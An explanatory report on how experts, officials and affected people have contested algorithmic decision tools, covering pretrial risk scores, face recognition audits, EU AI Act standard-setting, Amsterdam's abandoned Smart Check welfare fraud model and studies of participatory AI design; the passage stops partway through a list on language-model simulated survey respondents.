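Civil rights advocates had tried working within the fairness debate. *What Does Fairness Look Like?* (ACLU and NYU CRIL, 2018) reports on a two-day meeting in November 2017 where advocates discussed competing definitions of fairness with prediction specialists and people who ran pretrial systems.

In July 2018 a coalition brought together by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published a statement of concerns, titled *Pretrial Risk Assessments* on its website. The coalition wanted courts to end money bail and release most defendants without using risk scores. Its 119 listed signatories include bail funds, organisations of formerly incarcerated people, and research groups such as Data & Society, so experts and affected people were on the same side. The Leadership Conference's president, Vanita Gupta, argued that arrest data may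 reveal more about police and prosecutors than about defendants, according to Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018).

The coalition also set conditions for places that used the scores anyway. A tool should never recommend detention, and any defendant it did not clear for release should get a full hearing with a lawyer. Local people, including those harmed by crime and those harmed by imprisonment, should help oversee it. If an independent audit found that the tool had not reduced the number of people in jail, the court should stop using it until someone had recalibrated it to do so. These are design conditions, but most concern what happens to defendants, which a bias test can miss. The coalition said that an algorithm "cannot determine what level of risk warrants detention or release," but it left the use of error rates open and asked for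 community input on which fairness measure to choose.

A court could adopt the conditions and ignore the opening demand. Any group that opposes a practice and then explains how to do it well takes this risk. But saying nothing about design would have left defendants with less protection in places that already used the scores.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which supported the development and use of risk scores, replied on 31 July 2018. It said it shared the coalition's wish for less detention and less racial bias, and reaffirmed that the scores had a valuable role in achieving both. Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, had also supported the scores. Their national association, NAPD, and its partners had argued in the *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that worries about existing racial bias should not deter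 courts from using them. By March 2019 NAPD had changed its position. Its *Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) left it to local defence lawyers and affected communities to judge "whether, and how," to use a score.

### A team that changed its question

In 2016 Chelsea Barabas, then a researcher at MIT, was on a team that wanted to build software for auditing pretrial risk scores. The team hoped that more accurate and less biased scores would persuade judges to release more people. It invited community organisers who worked on pretrial justice to help design the software, but they refused. According to Barabas (2022), in *Refusal in Data Ethics*, the organisers objected that the scores measured the supposed danger of defendants when the same court records could show how judges behaved. They said the main problem was not inaccurate scores or judges who ignored them.

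The team dropped the audit software and built a tool that scores judges. *Studying up* (Barabas and colleagues, 2020) presents this as an example of "studying up", anthropologists' term for researching powerful people and institutions and not only those they control. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains how the tool works. Courts often score defendants for "failure to appear", so the team invented a matching "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, which it counted whenever a bail decision left someone in jail for more than 48 hours. Courts don't record personal details about judges as they do about defendants, so the researchers looked up each judge's age, marital status and education online.

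The finished model scored 79% on a standard test of how well a model ranks cases, compared with 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score for defendants. The two models predict different events, so the comparison works better as satire than as science. MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls the project "speculative", and its makers were not really proposing that courts sort judges by marital status. They had planned an ordinary study of judges' bail decisions, but the state that supplied the records considered the work too politically risky and paused it. Data owners can therefore also limit the questions researchers ask.

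Barabas describes a similar choice over electronic monitoring, in which courts make defendants wear tracking devices. A state official suggested that her team use court data to measure whether the monitoring worked. James Kilgore, a researcher who organises against such monitoring, pointed out that a much-cited earlier study had adjusted for 122 characteristics but left out jobs, housing and the strictness of the supervising officer. Barabas's team declined because it feared that its own study would have similar gaps and hide the harm. Its caution was reasonable, but declining to study a harmful practice can also leave it unexamined.

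Later evidence partly supports the organisers' interest in judges. In Kentucky, where judges received risk scores, releases rose at first, but more than half of the improvement had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The same article cites a study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was black. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. Even a perfectly fair score may do little for defendants if judges can choose when to use it.

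### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its mind

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American non-profit founded in the 1970s, had long encouraged courts to adopt risk scores. It expected the scores to reduce jail populations and racial disparities once judges saw how rarely released defendants got into trouble. On 7 February 2020 it withdrew its support. The institute said in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) that some places had released many more people but many had not, and that racial disparities had persisted in both.

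The Institute also described something close to displacement. It said it had heard objections about three years earlier from civil rights organisations, researchers and people who had been through the system, but had been too focused on fighting money bail to take them in. "We did not have the right people at the table," it wrote, mentioning in particular people directly affected by the courts. This is unusually good evidence, since organisations don't often admit such things. But the Institute was explaining its past after changing its position, and it can't know whether inviting those people would have led it to do so sooner.

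The Institute's main stated reason for opposing the scores was that they rest on data shaped by racism, "regardless of their science, brand, or age". People who use the discrimination frame may therefore reject a tool altogether if they decide its bias can't be fixed. Some researchers who study risk scores disagreed with the Institute in an open letter, and later recommended ways to address the criticisms and keep using the tools. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Robinson and Koepke, 2019), a review of the evidence, had found it unclear whether the scores typically cause a large and lasting fall in jailing.

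In 2018, California legislators passed a law to replace money bail with risk assessments, and the bail industry forced a referendum on it. In November 2020, nine months after the Institute's reversal, about 56% of voters rejected the law, so money bail stayed in place. The civil rights coalition wanted to end money bail without introducing scores, but voters could not choose that option because legislators and bail companies had set the question.

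### Sequence and cause

Even where bias tests came before approval, they may not have caused it. In hiring, the order of events fits the critics' account, but employers had other reasons to buy the software, including lower costs. In the courts, even the order is a problem for that account. Kentucky judges were already using risk scores in 2011, and Florida courts had COMPAS before ProPublica examined it. Research prompted by the 2016 dispute can't have caused those courts to adopt risk scores, though it may have helped some courts to keep them. Narayanan concedes that the common claim that small repairs hold back deeper reform is hard to test.

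No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials become more likely to keep a tool when experts describe its harms as measurable bias. The closest evidence comes from a natural experiment on judges in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. The predictions that judges received stayed the same, but the recommendations attached to them changed, and this affected the judges' bail decisions. This is good evidence that the presentation of a score affects how people use it, but it isn't direct evidence about the earlier decision to adopt one.

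A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give council members the same facts about a proposed score, randomly vary whether the briefing opens with the score's error rates or with ways to manage without the score, and ask what the council should do. The results would be useful, although a member's survey answer might not match her vote when she also has to deal with a vendor, a budget and residents at the meeting.

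### Face recognition took a different course

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of face-analysis software, is a clear example of expert framing. Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

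As critics of tech ethics would expect, all three companies had reduced their errors when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), most of all for darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Public pressure seems the most likely reason for the difference, though three companies are too few to prove it.

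But campaigners also cited the audit's error rates when they asked legislators to stop police using face recognition, even though the audit had tested software that guesses gender, not software that identifies suspects. Several American cities banned their own agencies from using face recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition market and Amazon paused sales to the police, though George Floyd's murder and the protests that followed probably influenced those decisions more than any audit. People had used the same audit both to improve the technology and to oppose it, so expert framing did not determine the outcome.

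The audit seems to have been useful to groups that objected to police surveillance because they already knew what to demand without researchers telling them. They could take that demand to city councils and use inaccuracy as one more argument for it.

### Who fills in the details of the EU's AI Act?

Legislators themselves decided whether to allow some uses of AI when they wrote the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the prediction of individual criminal offences. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The crime-prediction ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other tools that help the police assess the risk of reoffending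 count as "high-risk", so authorities may use them if the tools meet certain requirements.

Those requirements are broad. For example, providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act doesn't specify which measure of bias to use or how much is too much. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, settle much of that detail through their joint committee, JTC 21, which writes technical standards for the Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but they have a strong reason to follow a standard that the EU has officially recognised, because they are then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The committee could therefore end up choosing between ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness for much of Europe.

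Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) that industry and technical experts dominate this work, and that civil society groups take part unevenly because participation takes time and money. Alrawi makes the same complaint about the writing of the Act itself in an opinion piece, *Regulating AI without the people* (2025). He quotes Franciska Manuputty, a single mother whom the Dutch tax authorities, using an algorithm, falsely accused of childcare benefit fraud and ordered to repay €30,000. He wants member states to hold local public forums before they adopt plans for carrying out the Act. But he blames lobbying by large companies as much as rule by experts.

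Standards bodies are useful because legislators can't write test procedures for every kind of software, and small companies need to know what evidence will satisfy an inspector. The committee's work also gets some political oversight, since the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before recognising it, according to its *General FAQ*. Slides on the Council of the EU website mention a special task group on inclusiveness, set up to bring more kinds of people into the work. The range of experts on the committee has nevertheless become an issue in a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The committee has also begun to define who counts as an expert. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists among its published documents a 2026 standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists.

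Affected people have more of a role after the important choices have been made. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk tools could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. The Act's preamble suggests that these bodies could involve representatives of the people affected, but the article doesn't require it. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk tool contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. A claimant could use these rights to find out why a city stopped her payments, but they don't give her a vote on whether the city should score her.

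Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a later one, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. Partly for that reason, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for tools in areas such as policing, hiring and public benefits to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

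By October 2026 the EU had recognised only one standard for the AI Act, on how companies manage quality. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. The others are still in development, so in principle outsiders can still influence them. To do so, a welfare claimant would have to learn that a draft existed, read it, and send comments through her national standards body while the consultation was open. Even then she might be too late for the first edition, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that, to save time, they could skip the final vote on a draft that did well in consultation and deal with the comments in the next version.

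## What happened when an Amsterdam citizens' panel opposed a welfare algorithm?

Amsterdam already had an advisory panel on welfare, the Participation Council, through which welfare recipients could comment on the algorithm that would score them. In autumn 2021, city employees presented their plan to the panel, which advised them to stop. Officials changed the algorithm and continued for another twenty months before abandoning it.

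Much of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. The main article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), includes interviews with the algorithm's builders and opponents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the numbers. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals.

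### Why the city wanted an algorithm

Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The officials who began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) in 2019 wanted to show that a city could use such an algorithm fairly.

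In the existing process, a caseworker reviews each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, supplied figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

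The city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), this mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

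### How Smart Check scored an application

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which works out how much each characteristic should add to a score, so staff can see why someone scored highly. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. A score above 0.56 sent the application for further investigation. The designers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity.

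The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab heads the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, one of the groups the city consulted. He warned that a model trained on old cases can learn old prejudices. Lighthouse Reports found another weakness: more than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

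Officials judged the model's fairness by comparing what share of all applicants in each group it wrongly flagged. They reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that no group should bear more than its share. They also considered comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, but thought this measured the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all supported Smart Check. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register of public algorithms, also mentions assessments of Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights.

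### The panel's advice and the city's response

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. "We distrusted it from the start," she said of Smart Check. Two more meetings with the city did not change the members' minds. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

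*Slimme Check* (2024), the city's later article about the episode on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The panel thought that treating year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory. It considered processing so much personal data disproportionate, given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city's use of algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

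The 3% figure doesn't show whether the tool was disproportionate, because Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and caseworkers already read every application. If the tool had worked as promised, it would have spared some applicants a home visit. But the panel had no particular reason to believe that promise, and it was asking the city not to test the tool on people who depended on welfare.

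The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, and then continued the project. These changes dealt with the complaint about age and perhaps part of the complaint about privacy, but removing variables could not provide democratic control. The city's article nevertheless concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in development. Another page on Openresearch.amsterdam credits the panel with "valuable input on the design and use" of Smart Check, although the panel had advised abandoning it.

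Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole panel would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. He was probably right that no redesign would have won the members over, because they objected to the experiment itself. The panel could only advise, which puts it at the "placation" level of Arnstein's ladder.

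The panel's letter is good evidence of what organised recipients and their advocates thought, but weaker evidence of what the rest of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients thought, since nobody appears to have polled them. Someone who had been through a pointless investigation might have welcomed a tool meant to reduce the number of such investigations.

### The first test and the repair

In May 2022, two months after the panel's letter, the city's analysts tried the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports also compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

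| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. As in the dispute over COMPAS, the choice of measure affected which group seemed to need protection.

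Analysts tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and faulty applications.

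The correction worked, at least on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same chance of being wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did an existing disadvantage for full-time parents. The city missed the problem with parents because it had not checked whether applicants had children. It also didn't try to correct the bias against men.

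Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been informally advising the city on its AI systems for almost two years when he read about the plan in February 2023 and was shocked. In a letter to officials, he argued that correcting the model for nationality could leave it unfair to migrant women, and that correcting for that could leave it unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He thought officials had used every tool that responsible AI offers on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

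The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Officials had already worked on it for about four years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the council was "being informed" about the system, not asked to vote on it. The panel's complaint about democratic control therefore applied to the city's elected representatives as well as its welfare recipients.

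### Two accounts of the pilot

The pilot used real applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. The city and the journalists describe the results quite differently:

| | City's summary | Journalists' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Appeared to perform better than the old method | Hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating |
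| Unnecessary checks | Fewer wrongful flags | More investigations, with too many people wrongly flagged |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Reversed, now falling on women and Dutch nationals |

The journalists' account is better documented than the city's. Lighthouse Reports published its method, code and grouped data, while the city's summary gives no figures for the pilot. But Lighthouse's data came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

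It is unclear whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently of the model, which is a problem for both accounts. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, writes that the model replaced the old screening completely, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry describes an employee checking applications after the model had labelled them. If there was no independent screening, any claim that Smart Check was better or worse than caseworkers relies on comparing it with their results from another period, when the applications may have been different.

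The sources also give different dates. March 2023 was the planned start. The register has the pilot running from April to July, the city's summary from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. April is the likeliest start, because both municipal descriptions give it. The Lighthouse dates may refer only to the months covered by its data, in which case the two evaluations might not have used quite the same applications. (A separate page, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, but this looks like a slip for 2023.)

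The two descriptions of bias are easier to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 18% of the women. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen even if the model treated the sexes alike. Chance would be a much less plausible explanation if there were twice as many wrongful flags and the same 22% gap. So the journalists could find a gap in the results while the city remained unsure whether the model would keep producing it.

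Lighthouse Reports suspects that the extra investigations came from a threshold set too low for ordinary applications, because the model had been trained on so many suspicious ones. Raising the threshold would have been simple, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain. It showed that a bias correction that worked on past applications can fail on new ones.

### The decision to stop

De Koning could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to test and improve it. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. He also questioned using AI on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants.

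Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the elected city council, which appoints the aldermen, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He explained that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Council members asked for an extra technical session on the results, and on 17 April 2024 they agreed with his decision. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have spent the money on more staff to deal with people in person.

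The Participation Council no longer existed by the time of that vote. The municipality had decided on 24 January to abolish it, citing an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. The city executive had proposed the abolition on 12 December, about two weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement, but the timing is poor evidence of revenge, since he had just done what the panel wanted.

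For about a year the city consulted welfare organisations without a formal panel. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then set up a successor panel with six to twelve members, whom the city executive appoints. The members can advise on any plan or project, asked or unasked, but cannot block one. The executive must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time. Members of the old panel may not join because the city wants to give other people a turn. Van der Vliet and her colleagues therefore can't bring their experience of Smart Check to the new panel. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) amends the rules to reserve at least six seats for welfare recipients or people from their organisations.

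### Did experts displace the panel?

The panel's case fits displacement of agenda better than displacement of voice or authority. The members spoke for themselves when they met the developers and wrote their own letter, and the panel had never had any authority to lose. But the members asked whether the city should run the experiment, and the developers took from their answer a list of variables to remove. The developers worked for the city, however, and their superiors could have told them to stop. Expert approval made it easier for the city to continue, but no expert body forced it to.

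The experts did not all take one side either. De Zwart, a tech-ethics expert by any ordinary standard, reached much the same conclusion as the panel. He is a philosopher who researches the ethics of technology, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *H. de Zwart (Hans)*, and he co-founded the Racism and Technology Center. He used his position to question whether the algorithm should be used, a question critics say experts tend to neglect.

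It is hard to know how much either of them influenced the outcome. In its article, the city says the concerns that led it to end Smart Check reflected the panel's. This is partly true, because the panel had warned about discrimination before the first test confirmed it. But the panel's letter alone did not stop the project, and Groot Wassink acted only after an inconclusive bias analysis. If the analysis had been reassuring, the city might well have continued Smart Check without answering the objections about privacy and democratic control. Meanwhile, the applicants in the pilot bore the risk of an experiment that their panel had asked the city not to run.

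The alderman's standard was also very demanding. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch study's summary, likewise concludes that fairness measures alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination. Weerts finds it difficult to say whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud, but Amnesty International has called for a ban on government risk profiling, as van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026) reports. A city that requires certainty has more or less decided against these tools already, and could say so before spending half a million euros.

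### The caseworkers were biased too

While testing Smart Check, the city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about going back to a process with known biases. "It's a bit like no decision," he said. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

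This objection is serious because a wrongful home visit is just as upsetting when a caseworker orders it, and a city can test a model before it affects anyone. But the comparison doesn't clearly favour Smart Check as it stood, because the pilot produced more investigations without much improvement in finding errors. The objection better supports the extra year of testing that the team wanted, though that testing would have affected applicants unless the city used old cases.

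When the journalists brought up the bias in the existing process, van der Vliet replied, "But we have always said that." She could oppose the algorithm without defending the caseworkers. She and other advocates wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, fewer demands for paperwork and less suspicion from the city. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

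Stopping Smart Check did not by itself make the caseworkers fairer. A later letter from Gemeente Amsterdam records that in December 2023 the city council asked how officials were preventing bias in the handling of applications. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published their investigation. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a similar problem at UWV, a national benefits agency, where an internal analysis found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV's board had the analysis from December, and the minister called for an investigation after journalists reported it the following October.

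## How much power do participatory AI projects give away?

Amsterdam consulted its welfare panel about Smart Check only after drawing up a plan. Other teams invite affected people to help with an AI system from early on and call this participatory AI. The label covers everything from a short survey to a community that runs its own software, so it is a poor guide to how much power a project gives away.

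### Consult, include, collaborate, own

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) drew on nine older traditions of participation to build a framework for comparing projects. It covers four questions: why people take part, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form their participation takes. The answers can fall into any of four modes, shown here with an invented example.

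| Mode | What participants do | Example: a city's fraud score for benefit claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences, which the project team interprets | Claimants fill in a survey about the letter that announces an investigation |
| Include | Discuss options that the team has prepared | Claimants debate three possible appeal procedures |
| Collaborate | Create options together with the team | Claimants and developers draft an appeal procedure, and the city decides whether to adopt it |
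| Own | Decide how the process runs and what comes of it | Claimants set the agenda, hire a statistician and decide whether the city scores anyone |

A project can give participants a lot of say on one question and little on another. The city might work with claimants on the appeal procedure every week for a year and still refuse to discuss the score. Unlike Arnstein's ladder, this framework would show the difference, because it has a separate dimension for what is open to discussion. Delgado and colleagues want teams to be clear about what they are offering participants, but don't think every project should aim for ownership.

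### Eighty papers and twelve interviews

The same study applied the framework to 80 research papers, mostly from computing conferences, whose authors used participatory methods to design an AI system. The systems included social robots, content moderation tools and software for public services.

| What the project did | Papers, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
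| Had project leads choose the participants | 74 |
| Collected preferences or values, for example through surveys or role-play | 68 |
| Aimed to fit the AI to participants' preferences and values | 52 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Sought participants' help in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants influence the model itself, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
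| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

Most participation in AI projects is consultation. A typical participant met the team once, gave an opinion about screens or explanations, and never saw a decision about the model.

Delgado and colleagues also invited 23 of the researchers who wrote these papers to be interviewed, and 12 took part. Many wanted to offer participants more, but those in companies had to fit participation to targets set by senior managers. Academics needed publications and funding faster than they could build relationships, and one was "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course. One researcher admitted that the team had started with people it could easily contact and left out those the project was meant to benefit.

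Some of these researchers had little power to give away. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that legislation required the use of AI risk assessments in several interviewees' public-sector projects. Participants could discuss how to use the tool but not whether to use it. A researcher in that position can still tell participants who made the decision and when, so they know where to take an objection.

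### Would a refusal have been counted?

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, but the way the review chose its papers made that result likely. A paper qualified only if it described the design of an AI system, and a team that residents had talked out of building one might have had no such paper to publish. When community organisers refused to help the MIT researchers design audit software, the researchers did write about the experience, but they presented it as work on refusal and on judges. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, notes that feedback from affected people can contribute to such decisions, but a review of completed designs will tend to miss those cases.

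The zero is still informative, because participants who are free to refuse AI sometimes accept it. If 20 of every 100 teams offered a real choice and participants turned AI down in half of those projects, the ten refused projects would disappear from the literature. Ten of the remaining 90 would have offered the choice, so a sample of 80 should contain about nine. Finding none suggests that teams rarely made the offer, unless they made it and didn't think it worth mentioning.

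### Newer studies of companies and researchers

Commercial developers seem to consult mainly the people whose opinions affect sales. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Typical end users took part in 58% of the systems. The general public took part in 4%, although 28% of respondents said that their system affected it. People affected by a system they don't use, such as benefit claimants scored for fraud, took part in 11%, although 32% of respondents said that their system affected such people.

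None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said that managers, or a client's managers, gave them the objective. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and understood management's position to be that it would act if bad press threatened the company's numbers.

Kallina and colleagues compared these practices with guidance on responsible AI from 29 organisations. Twenty-six recommended participation partly to rebalance decision-making power, while only 11% of the practitioners said they involved people to give them agency. The researchers recruited most respondents through a paid survey platform and others through their own online networks, so the percentages are rough. But the gap between the guidance and what companies do is too wide for the sample alone to explain.

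Participants can also lose whatever influence they gained once the researchers leave. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 participatory projects and found that researchers usually initiated recruitment, most often of future users or people who create and label data. They also interviewed five researchers, three of whom said that tools they had built for non-profit partners were no longer in use. In some cases the researcher had moved to another university, and in others the partner had changed how it collected data. One non-profit had chosen not to use the algorithm in its daily work, though it benefited from the research in other ways. It had real power to refuse because it could ignore the software, which people scored by a government cannot do.

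The findings in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) look much more encouraging. It catalogues 131 participatory AI projects and classes 39 as community-led, the largest category. Participation was documented most often in defining the problem (85 projects) and rarely in developing the model (9). In the 80 papers, by contrast, participants seldom had a say in a system's purpose.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two collections were made. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for people to influence decisions, and excluded projects that merely tested a product on users. The catalogue therefore shows that stronger arrangements exist in many places, including Africa, where it lists 16 projects, but not how common they are. People who help define a problem also don't necessarily have the power to decide that AI is the wrong answer to it.

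### Stand-ins for the people affected

Many projects use proxy participation, in which someone or something stands in for the affected people. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children, actors for patients, and technology company employees for their own demographic groups. User experience specialists often acted as go-betweens. One AI researcher said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

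Consulting stand-ins is sometimes sensible. A teacher who has taught hundreds of children may foresee problems that no single child could describe, and a family in the middle of an abuse investigation may not want to attend a workshop. It becomes a problem when an agency counts the stand-ins as the community.

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined the records of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in and around Pittsburgh when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. Its process evaluation lists the outside participants as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the scored families appear as participants.

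They argue that official records favour input that an agency can count or act on, such as attendance figures and questions about data security. A demand not to use the tool fits none of the usual categories, so it tends to go unrecorded. Their evidence is 22 documents about tools in three American places, which two researchers read closely. Such documents show what officials chose to write down, and a parent may well have spoken at a meeting without anyone recording it. But a later official who wants to know whether families objected has only the record to consult.

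### Models that vote on a person's behalf

Software can also stand in for participants. In some projects, each participant chooses between pairs of options, such as which of two places should receive a donation. A machine-learning model learns from those choices and votes on that person's behalf in later decisions. One researcher defended this to Delgado and colleagues by saying that volunteers can't vote a hundred times a day.

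The model records what someone thought during the exercise, but the exercise itself can change their mind. The same researcher described participants who began by favouring places near them. After comparing a series of cases, they started to wonder whether poverty should matter more. A model trained on their early answers would keep voting for a view they had given up. According to the 2021 study, a person's model in one project would go on voting for an unspecified time even if their preferences changed. An expiry date and an easy way to withdraw the model would help, since the person would then at least control it.

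Language models go a step further, because they can produce answers for people whom nobody has asked. Tests of how well these simulated respondents match real ones give mixed results:

- Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model play each person from the transcript. The simulations matched people's answers to a long-running social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.
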